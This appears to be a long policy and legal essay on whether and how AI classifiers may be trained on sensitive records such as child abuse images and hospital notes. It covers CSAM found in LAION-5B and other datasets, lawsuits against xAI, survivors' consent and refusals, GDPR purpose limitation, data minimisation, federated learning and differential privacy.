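LAION, a German non-profit, published the dataset LAION-5B in 2022. It contains more than five billion captions with links to images elsewhere on the web, which developers download. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that 3,226 of the entries were suspected CSAM, of which outside experts had confirmed 1,008. Thiel worked largely with hashes and left confirmation to bodies such as the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, so he did not have to look at the pictures.

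LAION withdrew the dataset. In August 2024 it published a new version without 2,236 links that appeared on lists from the Canadian Centre, the IWF and Stanford. This removed the links from future downloads, but not from the copies people already had. Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025) note in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that early versions of Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, were trained on data that included at least some illegal material.

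The suspected images made up fewer than one in a million of the entries, so their effect on the finished models may have been small. That is some comfort to the models' users, but not to a woman who learns that developers around the world have been downloading a picture of her being raped as a child.

LAION-5B also contained medical photographs. In September 2022 Lapine, an artist in California, searched it for her face and found two pictures that her doctor had taken in 2013 to document her treatment. She had signed a form that allowed the doctor to use them only for her file. The doctor died in 2018, and nobody has established how the pictures reached the web. The technology site Ars Technica, which reported her story, found thousands of similar patient photographs in the dataset. An engineer at LAION suggested the best remedy was to ask the websites hosting the pictures to take them down,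 because LAION stores only links.

This answer is unsatisfactory for the patient because the website may ignore her, and removing the picture there doesn't affect copies that developers have already downloaded. If police photographs of Ruth's neck leaked, a scraper could collect them the same way, without anyone deciding to train a model on evidence. Purpose limitation failed Lapine because the people who later copied the picture never saw her consent form, which stated the purpose about as narrowly as anyone could.

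Abuse images have since turned up in a dataset that researchers used to build nudity detectors. The Canadian Centre reported in October 2025 that about 680 of the dataset's more than 700,000 pictures were known or suspected CSAM, and that over 120 showed victims whom authorities had identified or already knew about. More than 250 academic works had cited or used the dataset or the classifier built from it. Many of these researchers presumably wanted to protect people, but they had no authority to hold the images and did not know they had them. The news site 404 Media later reported that Google had suspended the accounts of an app developer who uploaded the dataset while testing a detector.

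Companies also find such material when they check their training data. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that NCMEC had received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025, and that the great majority came from Amazon, which had scanned training data gathered from outside sources. Amazon said that it had removed the images before training its models and had set its scanner to over-report rather than under-report. NCMEC complained that the reports were useless to investigators because Amazon did not say where the images came from.

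*U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives a much lower total, perhaps because it counts Amazon's scans differently. Neither total is a good measure of how much abuse material is in training data, because many reports don't establish what AI had to do with the case, and several may concern the same picture. American law also requires companies to report what they find but doesn't require them to search, so a company that reports nothing may have clean data or may never have checked. It would be unfortunate if Amazon's bad publicity persuaded its competitors not to check.

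Survivors have started to sue. On 26 August 2026 a woman identified as Jane Doe 1 filed a proposed class action against xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok. CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images* reports that the abuse began when she was of pre-school age and that images of it have circulated since at least the early 2000s. She alleges that xAI trained Grok on real abuse images and that Grok has generated new images of her. According to Daily Journal's *Survivor says xAI trained Grok on her childhood abuse images*, she also alleges that xAI used Grok's output as further training material. xAI did not respond to CyberScoop's request for comment.

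She argues that xAI's terms treat everything posted on the social network X as training material, so abuse images posted there probably went into the model. The suspicion is reasonable, but the terms don't prove it, because xAI could have filtered posts before training on them. Her images have well-known hashes, so xAI's records should show whether it checked for them. In a separate case, the plaintiffs' law firm, Lieff Cabraser, says an amended complaint accuses Stability AI of training early models on a dataset known to contain abuse images.

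These cases could also affect how American courts think about generated images. YAC News' *First Amendment protects possession of AI-generated child rape media* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects the possession of AI-generated CSAM because "no real child appears in them". A child may not appear in the output of a generator trained on images of her abuse, but those images arguably contributed to it.

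### Is a protective purpose enough?

Purpose limitation applies very differently to the two routes. Police seize an abuse image to identify the child and convict the offender, and a classifier that finds more such images serves nearly the same ends. Reuse within policing must still meet the Law Enforcement Directive's conditions. A charity or company would need to comply with the GDPR, but the purposes are closely linked, and British law has specific conditions for using sensitive data to detect crime or safeguard children.

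The compatibility test doesn't arise for a developer who scrapes CSAM by accident, because the developer collected the images itself and Article 5 of the GDPR requires a legitimate purpose at the moment of collection. No country accepts building a commercial image generator as a reason to hold pictures of a child's rape, and calling the project research wouldn't make possession lawful either. Criminal law usually punishes only people who knew or had reason to suspect what they had, but under the GDPR a controller is responsible for its data whether or not it has looked at them. Regulators can fine it only if the infringement was intentional or negligent. After 2023, a developer that scrapes the web without checking for hashes of known CSAM is plainly negligent.

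Deliberately training on these images is harder to judge, because possession itself hurts the person in the picture, which is partly why the law punishes it. Survivors quoted by Ballin and colleagues describe constant anxiety about who has seen the images. American victims can also receive a notice each time images of them appear in a criminal case. Law360's *Grok Makes Child Abuse Images For XAI's Profit, Victims Say* describes three plaintiffs who expect such notices for the rest of their lives. An organisation's good intentions may do little to comfort a survivor whose images it uses.

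A protective purpose can also justify a great deal. Police in Queensland, Australia, have used seized abuse images to keep up their cover among offenders on the dark web. They did this to protect children too, and it may have rescued some, but police themselves were showing a child's abuse to men who enjoy it. If a protective purpose were enough, the law would allow this, and it would also allow giving every technology company a copy of the British database.

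It makes more sense to ask what the training adds to the harm. Further use of the images can harm a victim in three ways: new viewers humiliate her again, new copies may leak, and she loses a little more control over the pictures. Training on police computers, with labels officers have already made, adds almost nothing to the first two harms. It does take away some control, and researchers have hardly ever asked survivors how much that matters to them. Sending a copy to a vendor adds to all three harms, so a vendor that wants one should have to explain why eyes-off training wouldn't work.

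The person depicted also benefits, which is unusual for training data. Ruth gains little from a classifier trained on her emergency note, but a classifier trained on abuse images may find pictures of the same victim that nobody has hashed yet, and a platform can then take them down. Classifiers also help when abuse images are collected by accident. LAION could remove only the links on existing lists, and finding the rest would require software that recognises unreported images.

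This is a strong case for training some classifiers on some real images, but a weaker one for every company training its own. If Thorn, OpenAI and the police already have classifiers that work, the next developer should have to show that its version would find children whom the existing ones miss, and that a smaller set of images wouldn't be enough. An independent body could test all the classifiers on the same images, kept in police custody, and publish the results, which would also show how far to trust the companies' figures.

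Permission to train should also specify where the classifier may run. Checking pictures that people upload to a public website is close to the purpose for which police seized the images. Scanning everyone's private messages intrudes far more on people who are not suspected of anything, and it needs its own legal justification.

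## What do victims want, and can their consent justify training?

Some survivors feel that any further use of images of their abuse continues the abuse, while others would agree to it if asked. Nobody knows how many hold each view. Consent can justify training on the record of an adult who understands the project and is free to refuse, but not on the record of a child whom the police have never identified or an adult who doesn't know the images exist.

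### What survivors have told researchers

Ballin and colleagues found no substantial research on what the people in abuse images think about lawful uses of those images, although there is plenty on how the images affect the police officers who view them. They searched because more researchers wanted to use CSAM, including chat logs, and it was unclear whether survivors' consent could be obtained.

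The most useful earlier source is the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Survivors’ Survey* (2017), with responses from 150 adults in several countries whose childhood abuse was recorded. Nearly 70% worried constantly that someone who had seen the images would recognise them. According to the Centre's *International Survivors’ Survey Sheds Light on the Issue of Child Sexual Abuse*, 61% believed that the recordings were online and 38% were unsure. The survey covered the abuse, its effects, treatment and legal proceedings, but not the training of software. The fear of recognition is a good reason to let as few people as possible view the images, but it doesn't show how survivors feel about a computer processing the images without anyone viewing them.

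A team from Monash University and Bravehearts, an Australian child protection charity, directly asked survivors of recorded abuse how they felt about the way such material is handled in police custody, including its use in research and technology development. Monash University's call for participants, *The survivors' perspective*, presented the project as the first to do so. The team interviewed 13 survivors and 11 professionals in policing, justice and policy, and collected 87 anonymous survey responses.

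Monash University's *Handle with care* (2025) reported that participants distrusted current practices and described continuing trauma from institutions keeping and using the material, even for policing, research or prevention. In a joint statement, participants wrote that for many of them such use "can feel like a continuation of the original harm".

Other survivors also see benefits. Bravehearts' *Research + Reform* quotes one who would struggle to know that even well-meaning authorities were circulating the material, but who also thought that "the use of it could help sooo many other children". Ballin and colleagues quote a lawyer for abused children who said several clients would have welcomed the police using their images to find abusers. The lawyer thought that consulting victims would give them "a sense of control". Those clients might feel differently about a software company using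 their images, since most victims want the police to catch abusers.

Kelly Humphries, a survivor and former police officer who co-authored the Monash report, said that some participants wanted institutions to inform and involve them and others did not.

The report makes six calls to action and 24 recommendations. The main ones include a notification scheme that survivors can opt into, a victim impact statement that stays with the material, better consent procedures, long-term liaison officers and a duty of care whenever an institution uses the images. It also recommends more use of Interpol's abuse database to find victims and offenders. Participants described distress, but the report does not conclude that institutions should stop using the images.

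### How far to trust these studies

Neither study can establish what share of survivors would accept training. The Monash team recruited only adults living in Australia, and not every participant appeared in CSAM. The sample was not random, and even a random sample of 87 people would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. Monash's announcement also groups research and prevention with law enforcement, so the distress it describes may come more from strangers viewing images in court than from training.

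The Canadian survey has similar problems. The charity recruited partly through therapists and support networks, and acknowledges that respondents were probably more likely than other survivors to be in touch with such services. It could not rule out that someone answered twice. Nearly half of the respondents described abuse by several offenders working together, which suggests the survey reached people with unusually severe experiences. Ballin and colleagues add that the responses came disproportionately from northern and western Europe.

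The direction of these biases is unclear. Survivors who are angry with the police may be keener to answer, or may refuse to take part in a project connected with the police. Monash's laboratory is a joint initiative with the Australian Federal Police and works on software for analysing abuse images. It had some interest in hearing that survivors approve, which makes its reports of distrust more believable.

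A larger survey is feasible. By September 2024, over 400 survivors had answered the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's questionnaires, according to its *Survivors' Survey* website. Researchers could add a few questions about particular arrangements. The question "Would you accept technology companies using these images?" will make most people imagine strangers scrolling through them. Researchers would learn more by asking separately about a program that police run on their own computers without showing anyone the pictures, and about sending copies to a vendor.

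### What valid consent requires

Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and people must be able to withdraw it at any time. For health data and other special category data, consent must also be explicit. The controller must be able to prove that it obtained consent.

Consent is free only if a person can refuse without suffering for it. According to the GDPR's preamble, consent is unlikely to be free where one side has much more power, particularly where the controller is a public authority. Consent must also be specific to a stated purpose, though under the preamble people may agree to an area of scientific research when nobody can yet describe the exact project. "Research into detecting partner violence" might be specific enough, but "improving services with AI" would not. For consent to be informed, a person must at least know who the controller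 is and what it wants to do with her data. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, and withdrawal stops future use without making past use unlawful.

These conditions work reasonably well for a survivor who volunteers her own story to a project she has read about. They are much harder to satisfy with existing records.

| Condition | Unidentified child | Ruth, while police investigate | Adult unaware of the images |
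|---|---|---|---|
| Freely given | Nobody to ask | Doubtful, because she depends on the police | Possible once she knows |
| Specific | Nobody to ask | Possible if the request names the tool | Possible once she knows |
| Informed | Nobody to ask | Possible, if someone explains it at a bearable time | Only if someone tells her about the images |
| Withdrawable | Nobody to withdraw | Easy before training, difficult afterwards | The same as for Ruth |

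Even when a child has been identified, it may be unclear who can consent for them. Parents normally decide for young children, but sometimes a parent made the images. A court or an independent guardian could decide instead, but would have to guess what the child will think as an adult. Under the GDPR's preamble, the right to erasure is particularly relevant to data that people agreed to share as children, so a project that relies on a guardian's consent should expect some of the children to withdraw it when they grow up.

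Police can't rely on consent as their legal ground under the Law Enforcement Directive, but a university that wants Ruth's statement for its own research might ask for her consent under the GDPR. Suppose the detective on her case passes on the request two weeks after the assault. Even if he is decent about it and doesn't care what she answers, she needs him to pick up the phone if her partner appears outside her new flat, so saying no to him could feel risky. It would be much better for somebody outside the investigation to ask her after the trial, and for the detective never to learn her answer.

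Her consent would also cover only her own data. The statement describes her sister too, and a single abuse image may show two children who later disagree about consent. In chat logs like those planned for PrevBOT, the Norwegian grooming detector, one offender's messages could involve dozens of victims. Developers could delete the parts that concern anyone who has not agreed, but that might leave little of a conversation or photograph.

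If Ruth changes her mind after the model is trained, the university can delete her statement from the training set. But the model may still contain parts of the statement if it memorised them, and developers can't easily remove the influence of one record from a trained model. Telling her "You can withdraw at any time" would be legally true but misleading. A better consent form would give a date before which withdrawal keeps her statement out of the model, and explain what the university can and can't do after that.

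Organisations should also decide before asking for consent whether they will honour a refusal. The ICO warns in its guidance that asking for consent is misleading if the organisation would go ahead without it. A hospital that intends to rely on another legal basis for training should tell patients so and let them object, rather than ask for their consent.

### Should anyone tell her that the images exist?

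Asking an adult for permission to use images of her abuse reveals to her that someone took them. In 2019, the legal scholars Suzanne Ost and Alisdair Gillespie examined whether the authorities should tell adults about such images at all. According to Ballin and colleagues, Ost and Gillespie concluded that the potential harms of telling them outweigh the benefits. But the analysis was theoretical and no survivors took part in it. Ost and Gillespie called for research on what victims and practitioners think, but warned against generalising from the views of a few.

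Police have an understandable reason not to tell victims that images of their abuse exist. A woman of 35 may have no memory of the abuse, or may remember it and believe that nobody filmed it. If an officer tells her about the images, she can't go back to not knowing, and she may spend years wondering who has seen them. The officer also can't ask whether she would want to be told, because the question would reveal most of what she might not want to know.

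If the authorities stay silent, however, they decide for the victim what she can cope with. She can't seek treatment, claim compensation or prepare for a stranger recognising her. She may also be in danger. Offenders sometimes secretly record children over webcams, which is known as "capping", and Monash University's *Be heard* explains that they may use the recordings to blackmail victims years later, as adults. Many victims first learn of the exploitation when police contact them, and officers have very little guidance on how to break the news. Monash researchers are now asking Australian adults whether they would want to know, and what support they would need.

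Ost and Gillespie's conclusion is probably too broad if it covers someone whom an offender is about to blackmail, but it seems right for training. Telling a woman can be worth the shock if it protects her from danger or gives her the chance to take part in a prosecution. It isn't worth the shock to get her signature on a consent form, especially when the developer can learn much the same from other pictures.

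Support services could learn some preferences earlier by asking everyone who reports childhood abuse whether they would want to be told if police ever found images of them. Because everyone would get the same question, asking it would reveal nothing about any one person. Some people would still find the question upsetting, so a counsellor would have to judge when to raise it. It also wouldn't reach people who have never reported abuse.

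Police can also be open about training without telling any victim about her own images. Ballin and colleagues distinguish between explaining how institutions might use abuse images in general and explaining how they will use a particular person's images. Police could publish a list of their training projects, with the purpose and safeguards of each. A survivor who knows that images of her exist could then ask questions, and one who doesn't know wouldn't find out from the list. Police would have to leave out technical details that help offenders avoid detection, but they could still say who holds the images and why.

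### What victims' rights laws add

The main victims' rights laws in the EU and the United States deal with criminal proceedings and don't mention training data, but they contain some useful ideas.

EU Directive 2012/29/EU entitles people like Ruth to certain information about their case, such as a decision not to prosecute, the time of the trial and the final judgment. Under Article 6, she can also choose not to receive information. Her choice generally binds the authorities, and she can change it at any time. A notification scheme for training could copy this rule almost word for word, but the directive does not currently require the police to tell Ruth that they have used her photographs in a training set.

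The directive also requires protection from secondary victimisation, meaning further harm from the way institutions treat a victim. Given what the Monash participants said, a survivor could reasonably argue that using her images over her objection causes such harm. The argument's obvious weakness is that this part of the directive is mostly about interviews, contact with the offender and giving evidence. But it at least gives her a legal way to raise the harm itself, which data protection law tends to approach through questions about purposes and safeguards.

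In July 2023 the European Commission proposed revising the directive to give victims stronger support and better remedies when authorities ignore their rights. It also proposed keeping a victim's contact details from the offender. Withholding those details wouldn't give Ruth control over training, but it would address the risk she is likely to care about most.

The US Crime Victims' Rights Act of 2004 gives victims of federal crimes the right to be treated with fairness and with respect for their "dignity and privacy". They can ask a court to enforce this right and appeal if it refuses, but they can't claim damages under the act. The act is also of limited use outside a prosecution. In 2021, in a case brought by a victim of the financier Jeffrey Epstein, a federal appeals court held that victims can't bring their own lawsuit under the act before prosecutors have filed charges. A survivor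 might therefore persuade a judge to stop prosecutors from passing her images to a developer during a trial, but she would have a much harder time challenging an agency that took them from an old database years later.

American survivors can opt in to notices about criminal cases that involve their images, and they can claim money from the offender after a conviction. Australia has no such scheme. The notices can be burdensome, but the scheme gives officials a way to reach survivors who have agreed to be contacted. Officials could use it to ask them, once, about AI training.

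### Other ways to give victims a say

An opt-out scheme costs little to run, and it suits victims who know about the images and have strong views. But it would treat victims who have never heard of it as having agreed, and unidentified children can't use it.

Before a survivor can opt out of an image dataset, someone also has to work out which images show her. Uploading her face to a matching system, or describing the abuse to an official, might be worse for her than doing nothing. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection insists in *Experiences of child sexual abuse material survivors* that websites must let people report harmful content without identifying themselves. An opt-out can't fully meet that standard, because somebody has to check that the request is genuine. A hotline that already knows the survivor could make that check and send developers only the hashes of the images to exclude.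 She would have to explain herself only once, and the developers would never learn her name.

Recording their preferences would let survivors do more than consent or refuse. A survivor could permit police research but refuse companies, ask to hear about each new project, or tell the authorities never to contact her again. Monash's proposed enduring victim impact statement could record these preferences if it stayed with the images when police shared them. Ruth's preferences could likewise stay with her statement and photographs. It is harder to decide what to do when a survivor records nothing. The residential-school survivors in *Fontaine* had been promised secrecy, so the records of those who expressed no preference were to be destroyed, but most victims have received no clear promise either way.

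A panel of survivors could speak for victims who cannot be consulted. Groups with the necessary experience already exist. The Phoenix 11, a group of women who survived recorded abuse, formed in 2018, and a male group, the Chicago Males, formed a year later. *Step forward. Take a chance. You're not alone* (Salter and Woodlock, 2024) reports both groups' reflections on their work as public advocates. A panel could question a developer about who will see the images and whether it needs another classifier. Its members would probably notice problems that engineers and lawyers miss.

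But survivors who are willing to do this work aren't typical, and eleven women can't consent on behalf of thousands of children. A panel's approval shouldn't override anyone's refusal. Institutions may also be tempted to set up a panel just for show. In Synergy for Justice's *Survivor Experts Recommendations on Survivor Engagement* (2026), survivors complained about rushed consent, unpaid emotional labour and too little support after consultations. They were describing consultation in general rather than panels on AI, but the same complaints would arise if a police force brought in survivors for an afternoon to approve a finished project. Panel members need pay, time, psychological support and the power to reject a project.

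Only statutory authority can cover everyone in a set of abuse images, including people who are unidentified or unaware. A statute can limit training to named purposes, restrict the images to isolated computers, require independent approval and set a deletion date. It can also require developers to check for recorded refusals before they begin.

The weakness is that legislators decide how much intrusion is acceptable, and they may not hear from those affected. Norway changed its law on police data in 2026 with almost no input from victims. The best arrangement would probably combine these methods, with a statute as the legal ground, a survivor panel to review each project, and a record of individual preferences for victims who want one. This takes more work than using consent forms, but consent forms do nothing for children who have not been found.

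### The case against a veto

If each survivor could forbid training on images of her abuse, a classifier might miss pictures it would otherwise have found. That would harm children whose abuse is still going on, and they can't express a preference either. Most people would accept some further intrusion on an adult to stop the rape of a child, and some survivors' comments suggest they would too.

How much a veto would weaken the classifier depends on which survivors use it. If survivors withdrew 500 images from a training set of 10,000, that would be one in 20, roughly the proportion of people in England who have opted out of sharing health records. If the refusals were spread evenly, and the avoidable part of the error followed the formula invented earlier for the hospital's classifier, that part would rise by less than 2%, which the developer would hardly notice.

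Refusals may not be spread evenly. Suppose 300 of the images show disabled children, and survivors withdraw 150 of them because people in that group have had worse experiences with institutions. If the same formula applies within the group, the avoidable error on images of disabled children rises by about 23%. The overall score could still look excellent, because these images are only a small part of the test. For a text classifier, refusals might cluster among women who fear that the police will give their details to immigration officials.

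This is a serious objection to an absolute veto, but nobody has measured how many survivors would refuse or what their images contribute, so the practical damage from refusals is unknown. Identified survivors may account for a small part of the material. By July 2017 the American hotline NCMEC had reviewed over 207 million images and videos, while police had identified about 13,200 of the children in its database, according to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the total includes many copies and offenders may have circulated thousands of pictures of a single child. But they suggest that a developer who left out every survivor who refused would still have a great deal to train on.

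Hash matching further limits what is lost when a survivor refuses to allow training on her pictures. If police have already confirmed the pictures as abuse, platforms can still find them by their hashes and remove them. But the classifier loses whatever the pictures would have taught it about recognizing abuse of other children.

Developers could estimate that loss without using the images of anyone who has refused. They could retrain the model without the images of a group of survivors who agreed, and measure how much worse it gets at finding similar images. If the result barely changes, developers have no good argument for overriding anyone's refusal. If the model gets much worse for one group, they could approach other survivors from that group before overriding any refusal, with a proper explanation and someone those survivors trust.

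A developer has much less reason than a court to insist on using a particular victim's photographs. Defenders of compulsory use can point out that in many countries, prosecutors can proceed with a case against the victim's wishes, and a court may look at photographs she would prefer to destroy. But the court needs those photographs because they prove what happened to her, while a developer can usually train on somebody else's.

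Refusals by identified survivors should therefore normally bind developers. If legislators want an exception for tools that protect children, they could let an independent body override a refusal when the developer has shown that the tool would otherwise miss a substantial number of victims and that no other data would solve the problem. General commercial products have no comparable case for an exception. Officials should explain any exception to survivors before recording their wishes, because a survivor who refuses and later learns that the refusal was overridden has lost control of the images again.

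## Can models be trained with fewer real records, or none?

Developers could train many models with far fewer real records than they collect, and a few with almost none. Regulators don't have to take a developer's word for how many are necessary, because training a model on fewer records and measuring how much worse it gets is a fairly ordinary experiment. Deciding how much worse is acceptable is harder, and no experiment can settle it.

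### Measuring how much is enough

Shanmugam, Shabanian and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Limit Data Collection via Scaling Laws*, turn data minimisation into a rule for when to stop collecting data. They build on earlier research which found that models tend to go through three phases as data accumulate. Models perform badly with very little data, then improve steadily, following the kind of scaling law used earlier for the hospital's violence classifier, and eventually improve very little with more data. Under the rule, a developer collects data in batches, fits a curve to the results so far after each batch, and stops when the slope falls below a threshold. Shanmugam and colleagues argue that it would be hard to call more personal data "necessary" once the curve is flat.

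The method was tested on recommendation data, such as film ratings. Fitting one curve to all three phases overstated the benefit of collecting more data. A hospital that extrapolates from its first thousand notes may therefore overestimate how much additional notes would improve its model.

Somebody still has to choose the threshold. Suppose that a classifier trained on 1,000 notes misses 20% of victims for avoidable reasons, and that this share falls in proportion to N^−0.3, the formula invented earlier. It would miss about 10% with 10,000 notes and 5% with 100,000. Suppose also that the hospital sees 1,000 victims a year. If it stops when another 1,000 notes would help it recognise less than one more victim a year, it will stop at about 23,000 notes. If it is willing to use 1,000 people's notes to recognise one more victim every ten years, it will continue to about 137,000. Data protection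 law doesn't specify which threshold is right, but a regulator can challenge a threshold that the hospital has stated, which it can't do if the hospital says only that more data helps.

In *Estimation of minimal data sets sizes for machine learning predictions*, Zantvoort, Nacke and colleagues (2024) used the records of 3,654 users of a German online programme for preventing eating disorders to predict who would drop out. They measured performance with the same ranking score Talkspace used for its suicide-risk model, on which 0.5 is no better than guessing. Performance levelled off between 750 and 1,500 users, depending on the type of model. Using all 3,654 users instead of 750 improved the score by between zero and about five percentage points.

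The choice of fields also affected performance. Thirteen selected facts about how people used the programme gave a score of 0.80. Replacing them with 129 facts about usage lowered it to 0.77. Adding about 50 questionnaire answers to the original 13 facts raised it only to 0.81, though the questionnaire was presumably the more intimate part of the record.

Too little data is also a problem. Models trained on data from 300 or fewer users scored up to 0.12 higher during development than on new people. Zantvoort and colleagues recommend at least 500 to 1,000 users. The GDPR requires data to be adequate as well as limited. A violence classifier that only seems to work could reassure a nurse who was right to be worried.

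Predicting dropout is a narrow purpose, but the models in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025) predict whatever comes next in a patient's record, much like England's Foresight. They were trained on 115 billion medical events and improved predictably with more data and larger model size. When the purpose is this broad, requiring data to be "necessary" hardly limits how much can be used, so regulators should settle how narrow the purpose is before they discuss how much data to allow.

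### Whose records can go?

In *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues (2024) used algorithms that select which entries to keep separately for each person and blank out the rest. In a dataset of bank customers, keeping 18.75% of the entries reduced accuracy by 2%, and keeping 6.25% reduced it by 5%.

They also ran one algorithm five times, keeping a quarter of the entries each time. No two runs shared more than about 26% of the entries they kept. Many different selections work about equally well, so hardly any individual's data are necessary. This strengthens the case for letting victims refuse, since a hospital that needs 23,000 notes and holds 200,000 can easily do without some of them.

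Shrinking a dataset protects people less than one might expect. Ganesh and colleagues found that an attacker who had the original images of handwritten digits could still match nearly all of them to their reduced versions when only about a fifth of the data remained. Deleting whole records at random protected people better than deleting fields, because a deleted record can't be matched to anyone. Leaving Ruth's note out is therefore much safer for her than keeping it without her address.

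The researchers also warn that minimisation tends to discard the records of people who resemble the majority. It might drop the record of a woman with an ordinary broken wrist but would keep that of a woman with a rare injury, because the model has few examples like hers. The woman with the rare injury is also the one a reader is most likely to recognise.

### Starting from zero

The first measurement should use no training records. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology commissioned the *Data landscape review report 2024 to 2025* (2026), which looks at companies that build online safety tools. One interviewee said that large language models can now classify content with much less training data, and according to the review, some need only a few examples or none. The research involved just 13 interviews and nine survey responses, but general models have improved a great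 deal since, so the point is probably stronger now.

A hospital could ask experienced nurses to write down how they recognise partner violence, give those instructions to an existing model, and test it on a few hundred notes. If the model performs well enough, the hospital doesn't need to train on its archive. If it doesn't, the hospital can use the result as a baseline when judging whether training on a first thousand notes is justified. *Small Data Explainer* (2025) recommends a similar assessment of what information the task needs, how much uncertainty using less data would bring, and whether related data or an existing model could fill the gap.

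### Photographs that people chose to give

An abuse-image classifier has to learn what harmless pictures of children look like, and developers often get such pictures from the web without asking permission. In June 2022 the AiLECS Lab, which Monash University and the Australian Federal Police run together, instead invited adults to contribute photographs of themselves as children through its My Pictures Matter campaign.

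The lab offered contributors good terms. According to Monash University's *Crowdsourcing to combat child abuse*, it would collect no personal information except email addresses, which it would store separately from the pictures. Contributors could follow each stage of the research, change the permitted uses or withdraw their pictures later. Rolan and Lewis (2024) explain the lab's reasoning in *The perpetual twilight of records*. They argue that people should be able to consent to specific purposes and revoke that consent later, and that technology meant to prevent the exploitation of children should not depend on exploitative data practices.

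The lab wanted at least 100,000 pictures by the end of 2022. In September 2023 it had fewer than 1,000 of the 10,000 it needed for the first phase, according to the Australian Federal Police's *AFP launches call to action to help combat child sexual abuse*. The lab does not appear to have announced a later total.

That is less than 1% of the target after 15 months, but it is weak evidence of how many people object. Most Australians had probably never heard of the campaign, and it takes effort to find an old print, scan it and send it to a project involving the police. Paying contributors or working with family-history groups might have helped. Still, projects that use consented data instead of scraping will probably collect much less data.

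Childhood photographs also can't teach a model what abuse looks like. The police hope the tool will learn from ordinary pictures to notice "what is different", but photographs from hospitals and war zones also differ from ordinary pictures. Developers could combine a model that recognises children with one that recognises adult pornography, so neither has to learn from abuse images. *Detecting sexually explicit content in the context of the child sexual abuse* (2024), a paper based on material labelled by a public agency's experts, acknowledges that some concepts transfer from adult pornography but expresses doubt that they are enough.

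Donated childhood photographs have smaller problems as well. A 45-year-old's are mostly film prints, whereas much of the new abuse material comes from phones and webcams. A birthday picture usually includes other children, who haven't consented. It is worth using donated pictures to reduce the number of scraped family photographs in a training set, but somebody still needs access to real abuse images to test the classifier.

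### Training without moving the records

Federated learning lets several hospitals train one model without pooling their records. The basic method, federated averaging, works like this:

1. A central server sends the same starting model to every hospital.
2. Each hospital trains its copy on its own records.
3. The hospitals send back the model's changed values and keep the records.
4. The server averages the values, usually giving more weight to hospitals with more records, and sends out the result for another round.

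If a hospital with 3,000 notes returns 0.2 for one of the values and a hospital with 1,000 notes returns 0.6, the new value is (3,000 × 0.2 + 1,000 × 0.6) / 4,000, or 0.3.

In *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026), Burkhart, Solo and colleagues tested federated training on 122,251 intensive-care stays from three American health systems. The models predicted 12 outcomes, such as death in hospital or the need for a ventilator. Federated training did nearly as well as training on pooled records, and most of the benefit came within five to ten rounds.

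But pooling itself achieved very little. It raised the average score from 0.810, for models trained only on each hospital's own patients, to 0.816. Local models became competitive once they had about 3,000 examples. The method is therefore most useful to small hospitals. One that treats a handful of strangulation injuries a year could learn a lot from larger ones, but a large city hospital would struggle to show that it needs other hospitals' records.

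Federated learning also doesn't reduce the number of people whose records train the model. If ten hospitals take part, all ten use their patients' notes for a new purpose, and each needs a legal basis and an Article 9 exception. Federated learning does avoid creating a single combined copy of the records that could be stolen.

The records do not stay entirely private either. According to *SoK*, the survey of data minimisation in machine learning, the server's operator can sometimes extract complete training examples from the values that a participant sends back. Hospitals can prevent this by encrypting the values so that the operator sees only their sum, or by adding random noise. DSIT's review found growing interest in federated learning among safety companies and academics, but only a few were exploring it.

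When one organisation holds all the records, the developer doesn't need to average model updates from several sites. The developer can send the training program to the organisation, as in eyes-off training on abuse images, and receive only the finished model. The organisation can test the model for memorised records before releasing it, which is harder when a dozen hospitals are exchanging updates.

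### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result. A training procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets X and X′ that differ in a single record, and for any set of possible results O:

Pr[A(X) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(X′) ∈ O] + δ

Suppose X contains Ruth's note and X′ is the same dataset without it. O could be the set of all finished models that would convince an attacker that her note was in the training data. Under the formula, including the note can make such a model only slightly more likely, and ε (epsilon) sets the limit. The table leaves out δ (delta), which is normally tiny. In the last column, the attacker starts out believing there is a 50% chance that her note was used.

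| ε | e^ε | A 1-in-1,000 result becomes at most | Attacker's certainty rises from 50% to at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 in 1,000 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 in 1,000 | 73% |
| 3 | 20 | 20 in 1,000 | 95% |
| 10 | 22,026 | No limit | 99.995% |

With ε = 1, Ruth has a meaningful guarantee, because an attacker could become more suspicious that her note was in the data but could not be sure. With ε = 10, the guarantee is practically worthless, because the formula allows the probability of a result to rise from 1 in 1,000 to certainty. The model still may not reveal her note, since the formula gives only an upper limit and real attacks may fall far short of it. But patients can't tell how much protection a company's "differential privacy" guarantees unless the company states ε.

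δ allows for a small chance that the guarantee fails. Suppose δ is one in 100,000. A program that published each patient's record in full with that probability would satisfy the definition, and with 100,000 patients it would expose one on average. δ should therefore be much smaller than one divided by the number of people in the dataset.

Hospitals also need to decide what counts as one record. If ε = 1 applies to each note and Ruth has six notes from emergency department visits, the guarantee for all six together is only ε = 6, and e^6 is about 403. Victims of repeated violence would get the weakest protection. The hospital can avoid this by applying ε = 1 to each patient instead.

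### The cost for rare cases

Developers usually achieve differential privacy by capping how far any one record can change the model at each training step and then adding random noise. This inevitably makes it harder for the model to learn from unusual people's records.

For example, a standard method for publishing a count with ε = 1 adds noise with a typical size of about 1.4. That is negligible for a count of 5,000 wrist fractures, but more than a quarter of a count of five strangulation injuries. Training involves many more values and thousands of steps, so the noise can obscure much larger groups. If few women have injuries like Ruth's, the noise that hides her also stops the model from learning to recognise other women with similar injuries.

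Eugene Bagdasaryan, Omid Poursaeed and Vitaly Shmatikov found in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019) that training with differential privacy reduced accuracy most for groups that were already underrepresented. In one experiment, a model that classified faces by gender became much less accurate for black faces than for white ones. A hospital that looked only at average accuracy could easily miss this.

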